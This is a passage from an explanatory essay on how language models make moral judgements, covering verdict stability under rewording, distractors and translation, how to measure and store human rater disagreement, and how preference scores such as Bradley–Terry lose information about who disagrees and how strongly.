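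A correlation of 0.87 means that a model mostly chose to break the rule in the dilemmas where it rated rule-breaking more acceptable. This is good evidence that a graded answer can reflect something more stable than a reaction to the word "no". It doesn't show whether a rating of 0.6 means the same thing in two models, or which of the five meanings of a score applies.

Stability under rewording also doesn't show that an answer is right. On a dilemma set in Rwanda about sacrificing someone, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a stance of −0.99 and Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +0.99. They disagreed almost completely, though each had a spread of only 0.01. At least one stance is badly wrong on the normative reading, and neither describes opinion well on the descriptive reading, since about 40% of the people in the earlier study chose the rule-breaking course.

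Ratings can also show an omission bias. One dilemma about assisted suicide has an action version and an omission version, and all 23 configurations rated the cost-benefit course more favourably in the omission version (+0.48 against +0.25 for Claude Opus 5 without reasoning). The other pairs did not show such a uniform pattern. Varying the scale and the wording does not correct such a preference, because the preference is part of the stance the method is designed to recover.

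### Stories that should make no difference

A verdict should also stay the same when irrelevant details are added. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put brief stories before moral questions. An unpleasant story might describe a smelly drunk man grabbing your sleeve at a train station. A neutral one might describe brushing out your hair after a party, and a pleasant one might describe a quiet breakfast with the newspaper. The word "Later" then introduced the moral question.

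In one test, the models chose between two actions in 687 clear-cut situations, such as deciding whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. In another, they judged 500 everyday acts from Delphi's Norm Bank as good, acceptable or wrong. The table gives the average probability that a model chose the action that follows a moral rule in the clear-cut situations, and that it answered "It's wrong" about the everyday acts.

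| | Follows the rule: no story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story | "It's wrong": no story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% | 33.4% | 35.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% | 78.3% | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% | 11.9% | 16.9% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 29.0% | 35.5% | 32.8% |

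The headline result is that an unpleasant story lowered Llama's score by about 30 points in situations where the right choice is obvious. But a neutral story lowered it by about 20 points and a pleasant one by slightly more, so most of the fall seems to come from having any extra text in the prompt. Only about 9 points depend on the story being unpleasant rather than neutral. Qwen's results fit an emotional influence better, because neutral stories barely changed its choices and unpleasant ones lowered its score by about 12 points.

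On the Norm Bank questions, unpleasant stories made Gemma and Qwen much more likely to condemn other people's behaviour. Stories also made GPT-4.1 more likely to condemn it, but a neutral story had a larger effect than an unpleasant one. The choice of model mattered more than any story. Without a story, the average probability of "It's wrong" for the same 500 acts ranged from 12% in Qwen to 78% in Llama.

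Shaw and colleagues also used 250 longer accounts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Unpleasant stories raised Gemma's probability of blaming everyone involved from 0% to 7%. The largest change was a fall in Qwen's probability of blaming the poster alone, from 49% to 12% after an unpleasant story and to about 22% after a neutral one. Irrelevant text can therefore change a verdict substantially, but the results do not show that unpleasant text consistently makes models harsher.

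Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and for Gemma and Llama the effect grew. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect in clear-cut situations but did not remove it. In one case, Qwen's written reasoning included the possibility that a bad experience with an untidy roommate might have put "the user" in a bad mood. This suggests another explanation for some of the results. In the clear-cut situations, the question "Which of the following would you do?" comes right after a story about "you", and a model may treat it as a request to predict what a person in that mood would do. A bad mood is relevant to that prediction, even though it has no bearing on whether to help a hit-and-run victim. This explanation fits the Norm Bank results less well, because there the models judged somebody else's act.

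Three of the four models are very small by current standards, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, dates from 2025. GPT-4.1's answers changed little in clear-cut cases, which suggests that this kind of distraction may affect larger models less, but within the same family the larger model was sometimes more sensitive to it. The experiment needs repeating on the chatbots that people now consult.

### The same dilemma in another language

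Translation is a more drastic rewording. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models' verdicts match people's in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The 2026 revision covers 13 models with public parameters. It reports weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the verdicts agree better with the recorded labels.

Farid and colleagues machine-translated questions from English datasets, including ETHICS, and kept the original labels. The models scored highest in English on all of these datasets. This could be because the labels came from English-speaking raters, so the team also translated a Chinese dataset labelled by Chinese raters. On that dataset, the models scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

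When the labels stay fixed, a difference in scores means that some verdicts changed with the language. Suppose a model matches the label on 90 of 100 questions in English and 80 of the same questions in Hindi. At least 10 verdicts changed, and as many as 30 may have, because changes in opposite directions offset each other in the scores. Comparing scores can therefore miss much of the inconsistency. Some of the change may come from imperfect translation, although Farid and colleagues checked the translations and found that they mostly preserved the meaning.

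A fourth dataset has labels that raters gave independently in each of the six languages.

| Language | Agreement with raters in that language |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

These figures are weaker evidence about consistency than they seem. If Hindi-speaking and English-speaking raters disagree, a model that gives the same verdict in both languages will score worse in at least one of them. The figures are more useful for answering a possible defence of the models. On the descriptive reading, a verdict perhaps *should* change with the language, because a question in Hindi may call for a prediction of what Hindi speakers would say. The models do change their verdicts with the language, but if they were predicting local opinion well, they would match Hindi-speaking raters about as closely as English-speaking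 ones, and they match the Hindi-speaking raters far less closely.

### People are swayed too

It may seem unfair to fault a machine for these results, because people's judgements also depend on irrelevant things. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which pleasant smells in a shopping centre made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, though critics have questioned the validity of some of this research. Costa and colleagues found in 2014 that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they read the moral dilemma in a foreign language.

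This reply is partly right for a system that claims only to predict opinion. If 60% of people say they oppose the dinner lie but only 50% decline to approve of it, a good prediction should change by the same 10 points when the question is reworded. However, this defends only the framing effects that people share. Cheung and colleagues found that most models leaned towards "no" and people did not. A model that answers no to both questions mispredicts people who would answer yes to one of them. Huang describes the models' inconsistency as far greater than people's sensitivity to framing.

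The reply that people make the same mistake is weaker for a system that offers moral advice, because a human mistake is no reason to build a machine that makes it too. People often withdraw a judgement when they learn that a smell or a choice of verb produced it, and Rawls's procedure would exclude such judgements as unstable. Millions of people may also ask the same chatbot, which pushes everyone who uses the same wording in the same direction. Friends who give bad advice about the dinner have different quirks, so someone who asks several of them may notice that they disagree.

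The guest can ask a chatbot "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" in separate fresh conversations, with any memory feature switched off, and compare the answers. This test works less well on a person, who would remember the first answer and could make the second agree with it. If Huang's curve is roughly right, the model's more likely answer to each question will contradict the other only when its stance on the lie is weaker than the effect of the wording. A guest who gets contradictory answers would do better to treat the model as undecided than to pick one of them.

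## What human disagreement is made of and how a system can store it

The 40 raters who said "not wrong" about the birthday-dinner lie may have done so for different reasons. One may have clicked the wrong button. A second may have taken "exhausted" to mean that the guest really was unwell, and a third may have imagined thirty other guests who would hardly notice one absence. A fourth may have valued both honesty and rest, as most of the 60 did, but given rest more weight. A fifth may have believed that a lie is wrong only if it harms somebody. Only the last two clearly disagree with the majority about morality.

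| Source of the split | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Careless answers | The same rater gives a different answer when the question comes up again |
| Different readings of the story | Raters retell the story differently |
| Different guesses about missing facts | The split shrinks once the story states the fact |
| Different weights on shared values | Raters change their verdicts at different points as the guest gets more tired or the dinner more important |
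| Different moral standards | Raters agree on the facts but not on what counts for or against an act |

Suppose researchers write one version of the story in which the friend has cooked for two and another in which thirty people are coming. If 90% of raters condemn the lie in the first version and 15% in the second, most of the original disagreement came from raters assuming different numbers of guests. The original split of 60 to 40 would result if 60% of the raters had pictured the small dinner and the other 40% the large one.

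Weights and standards are harder to separate. Researchers could describe a rater who thinks lying is always wrong as having a different standard or as giving honesty unlimited weight. In practice, they can check whether any realistic change in the facts alters the rater's judgement.

People who study data labelling have drawn up similar lists. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes vague instructions, items that contain too little information, and labels that depend on the labeller's values. Clearer instructions can fix the first problem (by saying whether "wrong" includes "rude", for instance) but not the second. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a post with a slur that its targets have reclaimed, where nobody can tell whether it is hate speech without knowing who wrote it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses a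 simpler division between noise, which comes from mistakes and unclear guidelines, and signal, which comes from personal beliefs. The raters who guessed differently about the guest list don't fit well in either category, since they made no mistake and may have the same values.

### Asking the same person again

Carelessness is the easiest source to measure. Researchers can put the same question to the same people twice and compare how often a person contradicts themselves with how often two different people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the difference between these rates measures persistent disagreement. If *pₐ* is the probability that rater *a* says "wrong" on any one occasion, then

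*D*(different people) − *D*(same person) = 2 × the variance of *pₐ* across raters

In the dinner poll, two randomly chosen raters disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The poll would look the same whether every rater has a fixed view or every rater answers at random with the same 60–40 odds. If views are fixed, nobody contradicts themselves when asked again, so all 48 points are persistent disagreement. If answers are random, each person also contradicts themselves 48% of the time, and subtracting that rate leaves no persistent disagreement.

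Now suppose that people give the opposite of their settled view 10% of the time. When asked twice, they contradict themselves 18% of the time, which leaves 30 percentage points of persistent disagreement. Because slips push any split towards 50–50, the settled views must divide 62.5 to 37.5. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) makes a similar correction for emotion labels by estimating how often each annotator reports noise, on the grounds that raw splits overstate how ambiguous a text is.

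People sometimes answer the same moral question differently when asked again. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports a study that asked 1,410 people, over five sessions, which of two patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. Answers were steadier for two of these choices than for the other four, so a single rate of accidental slips would not fit them all. People who remember their first answer may repeat it just to be consistent, so a similar earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), swapped the patients' positions and shuffled their details to make repeats harder to recognise. Raters may change an answer through carelessness, but also because they are torn or have reconsidered.

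Repeating the question can't separate the other four sources, because a rater can repeat a misreading as consistently as a principled judgement. One option is to ask the raters why they disagreed. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, went back and classified their disagreements. They had originally chosen identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and also counted differing answers that they accepted as equally correct, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because people had interpreted the comment differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) summarises work by Sandri and colleagues (2023), who also found that subjectivity was the main source of disagreement about offensive language. Neither result gives the proportions for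 moral verdicts on acts. Annotators explaining a disagreement to a colleague may also find it more comfortable to blame the wording than the colleague's values.

Adding raters has a limited effect on this disagreement. It makes the result depend less on who happens to answer, and it makes random slips less likely to change which side has the majority. But if people slip 10% of the time and their settled views split 62.5 to 37.5, even a poll of 100,000 will show a split of about 60 to 40. Attention checks and repeated questions deal with slips better, and a fuller story reduces misreadings and guesses. Differences in weights and standards remain however many people answer. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) also notes that extra annotations do not necessarily make a majority vote more reliable.

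Discarding unusual answers to clean the data can remove sincere dissent. *NUTMEG* (2025) tries to avoid this by using information about raters' groups and treating disagreement as genuine when members of a group share it. A thoughtful rater whose view is rare in every group may still be mistaken for a careless one.

### Four ways to store the split

| What the system stores | Record of the dinner poll | What is missing |
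|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Wrong" | The 40 dissenters |
| Soft label | 60% "wrong", 40% "not wrong" | How many people answered, and who |
| Dirichlet distribution | The split, and how firmly the votes establish it | Who gave which answer |
| A model of each rater | Each rater's answer, and a prediction of their answers to new cases | Their reasons |

The choice affects what a model learns, because training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy:

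*L* = −Σ *qₖ* ln *pₖ*

Here *qₖ* is the share that the label gives to answer *k*, and *pₖ* is the probability that the model gives it. For the dinner lie, the losses are:

| | Model gives "wrong" 0.60 | Model gives "wrong" 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against the soft label | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| Loss against the majority label | 0.51 | 0.05 |

A model trained on the soft label does best by predicting 0.60. Training on the majority label instead pushes its prediction towards certainty, so it learns to answer a divided question as though everyone agreed.

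When each story is labelled by majority vote, adding raters hides more of the disagreement. For stories that 60% of the population would call "wrong", the majority of three raters says "wrong" about 65% of the time, and a model that cannot tell the stories apart will learn a probability near 0.65. With 101 raters per story, the ratings give a much better estimate of the 60/40 split, but the majority says "wrong" about 98% of the time, so the model will learn a probability near 0.98, as if almost everyone agreed.

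Majority labels can also be inconsistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two posts that contain the same offensive phrase but go to different raters. Most of one group object to the phrase and most of the other don't, so only one post is labelled hate speech, although each rater may be consistent.

A soft label records how votes were split but treats three votes out of five the same as 60 out of 100. A Dirichlet distribution can preserve that difference. A simple way to build one is to start with a count of 1 for each verdict and add the votes. With three votes to two, the majority verdict's estimated share is then 57%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. With 60 votes to 40, the standard deviation is about 5 points.

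### Modelling each rater

Davani and colleagues went further and predicted each rater's answer separately. In their most successful design, one shared network reads the text, and a small final layer for each rater predicts that person's label. They tested it on 27,665 social-media posts that 18 raters had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. When they took the majority of the predicted answers, the design scored 59.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure of how well predictions match the labels, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary model trained on majority labels. Eighteen separate models, one per rater, scored 53.5, presumably because each learned from only one person's labels. They also took about 158 minutes to train, compared with 22 for the shared design.

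The gain in accuracy is modest and wasn't consistent in a second dataset, about emotions, where the shared design scored higher on two of six emotions, or four of six after Davani and colleagues removed raters with few answers. The ranges of scores largely overlapped. The evidence is stronger that the spread among the predicted raters followed real disagreement better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did. The predictions can still be badly wrong on a single case. Everyone who rated a post saying that it's OK to be a Nazi called it hate speech, but only 44% of the predicted raters did.

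A compromise is to group raters who tend to agree and model each group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this worked better than both majority labels and a model for every individual, with less computation.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) model individual raters so that a builder can choose whose opinions count. They argue that the split alone does little to help someone make a decision, because it doesn't show who disagrees or why. Suppose most of the 40 people who excuse the dinner lie have a chronic illness and friends who have often doubted their tiredness. A builder might think that they understand the case better than the others, or that they are too ready to sympathise with the guest. A builder who saw only the 40% figure would have no reason to consider either possibility.

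Their system predicts a rater's answer from the text, that rater's earlier answers and the groups the rater belongs to. They trained it on 107,620 online comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. The builder specifies a jury's make-up, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit, averages the predicted scores within each and reports the median of those averages. It also shows how often other juries with the same make-up would have decided differently.

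Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries to judge toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default. This changed the outcome for 14% of comments. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a model that did not account for who was rating.

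The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the moderators' juries were better. Somebody has to decide who sits on a jury, and that is partly a moral decision. Whoever recruits raters for a majority vote makes the same decision, often without noticing, but a jury at least makes it visible enough to dispute. The jurors' votes are also only predictions. Most of these raters had labelled about 20 comments, so the system probably relies heavily on what similar people said, and it may wrongly predict the votes of raters who often disagree with their group.

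### When majority answers contradict each other

Another guest, Nadia, told the host "I'll be there" and then didn't come. Three raters each answer three questions about her. They all accept that she did wrong if and only if she promised to come and breaking such a promise is wrong.

| | Did she promise to come? | Is breaking such a promise wrong? | Did she do wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
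| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater's answers are consistent, but the three majority answers cannot all be true. A system that learned all three would answer that Nadia broke a promise, that breaking it was wrong and that she did nothing wrong.

List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss this paradox and a more general theorem they had proved two years earlier. Roughly, no procedure for combining judgements can guarantee consistent results on connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of answers from each person, counts everyone equally and applies the same rule to every question.

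A builder can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of those conditions. If the raters vote only on the first two questions and the system deduces the third answer, the verdict is that Nadia did wrong, although two of the three raters think she didn't. If they vote only on the third, the verdict is that she did nothing wrong, but the system can't justify it with the majority's answers to the first two.

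Soft labels avoid the contradiction too. Two thirds of the raters say she promised, two thirds say that breaking such a promise is wrong, and one third say she did wrong. These shares are consistent, and the contradiction appears only when someone turns each into a yes or no. But the first two shares don't determine the third, which could be anything from one third to two thirds depending on how the answers overlap. A model of each rater can preserve this overlap because it keeps each person's answers together.

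### The best score anyone could get

Scruples was an early attempt to apply these ideas to moral verdicts. It contains 626,714 judgements on 32,766 anecdotes, plus 10,000 pairs of actions. Nobody can predict exactly how each member of a divided forum will vote, so Lourie and colleagues wanted to know how well any system could do.

They imagined an ideal predictor that gives the true split for every story but cannot predict individual votes. To estimate its loss, they fitted a Dirichlet distribution to the splits across the collection. They combined this with each story's own votes to get a range of plausible true splits, and averaged the loss over that range. In a simulation of the anecdotes, where they knew the true loss, the estimate was off by about 0.1%.

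For the anecdotes, the best attainable cross-entropy was 0.74. The best model from Lourie and colleagues, based on the 2019 language model RoBERTa, scored 1.03. Guessing evenly among the five possible verdicts scores 1.61, but that is a weak baseline. Always predicting the forum's overall split would score about 1.13, by the frequencies they report, so the model closed only about a quarter of the gap between that baseline and the best attainable score. It did better on the pairs of actions, scoring 0.57, compared with a best attainable 0.50 and 0.69 for tossing a coin. Lourie and colleagues suggest that complicated stories gave the models more trouble than basic moral judgements did.

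Changing the labels helped only slightly. On a development set of anecdotes, RoBERTa scored 1.043 with majority labels and 1.027 with either soft labels or a Dirichlet distribution, where lower is better. That closes about 5% of the gap to the best score. Lourie and colleagues had already applied temperature scaling to every model, which probably removed much of the false certainty that majority labels create. Treating each vote as a separate training example gave 1.045, perhaps because a few stories with thousands of votes dominated the training.

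### Whether chatbots divide as people do

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether general language models reproduce the split in human judgements. They took 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 on the same Reddit forum and had GPT-4o-mini retell each one in neutral terms. To reduce the chance that models would recognise the forum and repeat its habits, they kept only the 7.2% of retellings that GPT-4o-mini never identified as coming from it. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma.

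Russo and colleagues had each model judge each dilemma as many times as people had, then compared the share of people who called the act acceptable with the share of the model's answers that did. If 60% of people call the act acceptable and the model does so in 90% of its answers, the gap is 30 points. The average gap was 23 points for the closest of ten models, OpenAI's o1, and 34 for the furthest. A panel that drew its answers from several models had an average gap of 22 points, slightly smaller than that of any single model.

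The gap between the models' judgements and people's widened as human consensus fell. Models matched people well when at least 90% of commenters agreed, but on the most evenly divided dilemmas the gap was about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel. The models usually settled on one verdict, most often "acceptable".

If a model rarely varies its answer, the gap between its answers and people's will widen as people become more divided. A model that always gave the majority verdict would miss by 5 points when people divide 95 to 5, and by 45 when they divide 55 to 45. The pattern therefore shows that the models are much less divided than the forum, but it doesn't show that they judge hard cases badly. A thoughtful friend asked the same question 32 times would also tend to give the same answer, and that would be a failure only if the aim were to predict how the crowd divides.

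The method may also add to the gap. The commenters had read the original posts, while the models read shortened retellings, so if a retelling left out a detail, the two groups could be judging different stories. Russo and colleagues also discarded the forum's less common verdicts, including "not enough information", the only one meant for posts that are missing a fact.

The researchers then compared the reasons people and models gave. A program extracted the values mentioned in their explanations, and the researchers grouped 3,783 expressions into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appeared on both lists. Autonomy differed most, accounting for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

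Models thus seem to use familiar human values but to return to a few of them far more often. The comparison is a little unfair, since it sets a handful of models against a large crowd, and any one commenter may have favourite values too. It is still relevant to advice, because many people may consult the same model. (Agreement on the verdict doesn't guarantee agreement on the grounds either, as Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found.)

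As a remedy, Russo and colleagues drew a new short, weighted list of values for each answer and told the model to judge by it. To generate the lists, they counted how often people invoked each value overall and used a Dirichlet distribution to let the proportions vary by topic. In the dinner case, one list might stress honesty and respect and another autonomy and self-care, which could lead to different verdicts. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and the top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Lists based on six broad moral categories from psychology did not improve on the existing methods.

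The improvement is large, but it needs an independent check. Russo and colleagues calculated the overall frequencies from all the human explanations in their dataset, apparently including those for the dilemmas on which they tested the method. They also report a gap of only 5 points on the most divided dilemmas. If a model had exactly a 50% chance of saying "acceptable" and gave 32 independent answers, its answers would still differ from an even split by about 7 points on average. The divided dilemmas may have had more comments than the others, which could explain the small gap.

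The remedy also works only across repeated answers. The guest who asks once gets a verdict based on one randomly drawn list and cannot tell that another draw might have reversed it. Russo and colleagues recognise that users often see a single reply, and suggest combining several moral perspectives in one response.

The models in the study are now old, and little research covers newer ones. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) found that newer releases leaned more firmly towards keeping moral rules in ambiguous dilemmas, which suggests that the problem has not gone away by itself. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) says that many papers measure the mismatch between a model's answers and the distribution of human values, but few try to correct it. Its approach uses data that record the distribution of values for every question.

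### Whose disagreement the data contain

Even a perfectly stored split in opinion describes only the people who answered. Delphi's raters were mostly white, educated Americans, though its answers reflect some norms from other places. Jiang and colleagues report that it labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But its coverage of other cultures is patchy, as its mistake about eating with the left hand in India showed.

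Soft labels would not have prevented this error. If 95 of 100 American raters see nothing wrong with using the left hand, the soft label shows near-unanimity, and a Dirichlet distribution also indicates that the sample was large enough to be confident. Adding a few Indian raters hardly helps. If 95% of 90 Americans and 10% of 10 Indians call it fine, the combined share is still 86.5%, which describes neither group.

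The two groups also may not be disagreeing about morality. Many of the Americans may not know how the gesture looks to others at an Indian table. If they called it rude after learning this, the disagreement would have come from a missing fact. If they still saw nothing wrong, the groups would differ in their values or standards. These cases look the same in a dataset that stores only nationality and verdict.

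People within one country also differ in what they know. Davani and colleagues cite a study of tweets about gangs that found that people from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. They point out that such people are rare on crowdwork platforms and would lose a majority vote.

Telling a model to imitate a missing group is a poor substitute for asking its members. When Russo and colleagues told models to answer as a forum member of a particular age and gender, the gap was slightly larger than for the GPT models without those instructions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study that gathered decisions about self-driving-car dilemmas from people in 230 countries, which is a better source for at least that narrow topic. No comparable data supports Delphi's answers about table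 manners. Jury learning can't supply the missing groups either, because Gordon and colleagues draw their jurors from the dataset, and their program excludes any group that has too few members in it. A builder who wanted an Indian jury for the left-hand question would have to recruit Indian raters first.

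## How an answer should change when people disagree with it

The public put more than four million questions to Delphi's online demo, and some of the answers were plainly prejudiced. To correct them, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 of the questions, including about 13,000 on gender, 16,000 on race and 30,000 on other social identities such as religion and nationality. They showed each question, with Delphi's answer, to at least three crowdsourced annotators, who changed the answer if they thought it was wrong. This produced 200,000 new pairs of questions and answers. When annotators disagreed, the researchers kept all their answers. They then trained a new version, Delphi+, on the Norm Bank and the new pairs together.

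Users of the demo supplied the questions, and the annotators supplied all the corrections. The annotators saw Delphi's answer before giving their own, which may have led some of them to accept a verdict they wouldn't have reached alone.

To measure the effect, the builders repeated their human-rights test, which combines 38 rights from the Universal Declaration with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Any failure by the model to agree counts as an error. The error rate fell from 1.3% for Delphi to 0.7% for Delphi+, or from about 105 statements to about 55. Accuracy on the Norm Bank stayed the same.

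The improvement was uneven. Errors about socio-economic groups, such as poor or rich people, fell from 6.07% to 2.02%. That fits a drop from 30 mistakes to 10, which would account for about two fifths of the total gain. Errors about religious groups rose from 0.22% to 0.44%, which probably means two mistakes instead of one. Delphi had made no errors about gender or sexual orientation to begin with, so this test couldn't detect any benefit from the 13,000 questions on gender.

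Wording mattered more than the new data did. When the statements said that people "should have" a right, the original Delphi failed on only 0.19% of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that "have the right" prompts the model to describe the world as it is, in which some groups are denied their rights. If so, some of the improvement may come from a change in how the model interprets a sentence rather than from reduced prejudice.

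### Counting the people who object

Suppose a system calls the birthday-dinner lie wrong because 60 raters said "wrong" and 40 said "not wrong", and its builders now want to let users influence the verdict. Of 100 users who read it, half accept it and half reject it, but annoyed people are more likely to respond. Of the 50 who reject it, 40 click "disagree", while only 10 of the 50 who accept it click "agree".

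| Views counted | "Wrong" | "Not wrong" | Share saying "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original raters only | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Raters and the users who responded | 70 | 80 | 47% |
| Raters and all 100 users | 110 | 90 | 55% |

Simply adding the clicks reverses the verdict, although the users' real opinions would not.

If the builders knew that 80% of objectors and 20% of supporters respond, they could divide each count by its response rate (40 / 0.8 and 10 / 0.2) and recover the true split of 50 to 50. Usually they won't know the rates, because they don't know what the silent users think. Based on the 50 clicks alone, between 40 and 90 users could reject the verdict, so the combined share saying "wrong" could be between 35% and 60%. The builders could narrow that range by choosing some users at random and following up until nearly all of them answer.

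Even a complete count of users' judgements would include people with a stake in the answer, since many who ask whether it was wrong to lie to a friend have just done so. Rawls excluded the judgements of anyone with something to gain, and the original raters had no such stake. Builders who pool the two groups lose that distinction, so it would be better to store the users' split separately from the raters'.

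Open voting is also easy to manipulate. If the original raters split 60 to 40, 21 extra votes for "not wrong" would change the majority, and one person with 21 accounts could cast them. Allowing one vote per verified person would stop that person, but not a forum that sends its members to vote. Random invitations work better against both. If there are 500 campaigners among a million users and the builders invite 1,000 users at random, they have about a 39% chance of inviting any campaigners.

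The drawback is that people sometimes organise because a verdict affects them. If a system said it was selfish to take a wheelchair onto a crowded bus, wheelchair users might well protest together, and they would know things about buses that most raters don't. A random sample would include few of them. One compromise is for the builders to review verdicts that draw objections, organised or not, and then have randomly chosen raters read the objectors' reasons before voting. In Delphi+, users' questions similarly determined what the annotators looked at, but the annotators didn't get anyone's reasons.

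### What a preference score leaves out

Chatbot developers mostly learn from comparisons between replies. The formula given earlier for turning these into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If a share *p* of people prefer reply A to reply B, the gap between the scores that fits best is

*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Suppose reply A to the exhausted guest is that the lie was understandable, and reply B is that it was wrong. If 60% of people prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41.

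The gap is 0.41 however strongly either side feels. The 60 may find A slightly more pleasant while the 40 find it outrageous. If each of the 60 gains 1 unit from A and each of the 40 loses 10, the average effect of choosing A is −3.4. Or the 60 may feel strongly while the 40 hardly care. If each of the 60 gains 10 and each of the 40 loses 1, the average is +5.6. These averages assume that people's feelings share a unit, but even if they do, we can't work out the average from the comparisons.

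Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this problem as *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the scoring model's input. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information that could determine whether they can afford college. Nobody's income appears in the training data, so the model cannot distinguish a mild preference from a serious need.

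They prove that, with enough data, Bradley–Terry scores rank the options in the same order as the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the others on average. Its results can be surprising. Suppose 100 people compare three replies to the guest:

| Reply | Strict group (60 people) | Lenient group (40 people) | Average share preferring it to another reply |
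|---|---|---|---|
| "It was wrong" | First | Last | 60% |
| "It was wrong but understandable" | Second | First | 70% |
| "There was nothing wrong with it" | Last | Second | 20% |

The mixed reply gets the highest score, although 60 of the 100 people prefer the plain "It was wrong". Without the third reply, the plain one would have won by 60 to 40. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers tested. The mixed reply's win isn't obviously bad, since nobody ranks it last, but probably no one chose the scoring rule for that reason.

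The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the strict group falsely claimed to prefer "There was nothing wrong with it" to the mixed reply, the mixed reply's average would fall to 40% and the plain reply would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that data labellers have this incentive, though to act on it they would need to know roughly how everyone else will vote.

Preference scores rank options correctly by average benefit when hidden context affects every option in the same random way. This describes careless clicking fairly well, but not disagreement about the Pell Grant, which matters enormously to one group. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method using only comparisons can recover the ranking by average benefit in every case. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because they don't contain the missing information.

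Their partial remedy is to have the model predict a range of scores for each reply. A wide range is a sign that people judge the reply by different standards. They tested this on comparisons that Anthropic had collected, half of them about which reply was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. In one version of the method, the text of the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness half, and 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness half. The figure fell to 53% when it trained on both without being told which was which, so the method had detected that the comparisons used different standards.

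The ranges can also make a system more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary scoring model trained on both halves preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. Another version of their method, when it judged each reply by the bottom of its range, preferred the harmful reply 13.4% of the time but was 2 points less accurate at recognising helpful replies. When it didn't use the bottom of the range, it preferred the harmful reply 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model. Caution is sensible when the danger is a harmful instruction, but it could be a mistake with the dinner lie, because any clear verdict will displease somebody and a system that avoids low scores may end up saying very little.

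More recent methods try to preserve disagreement in the answers. Russo and colleagues (2025) use their changing lists of values, *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses training on recorded splits, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) uses a model for each group of like-minded raters. All of these methods can represent an objector more faithfully than a single score does, but they don't establish whether the objector is right.

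### When disagreement is evidence of a mistake

Philosophers have debated how much confidence a person should lose when they learn that somebody disagrees. They concentrate on disagreement between *peers*, people who are equally well informed and good at judging the question.

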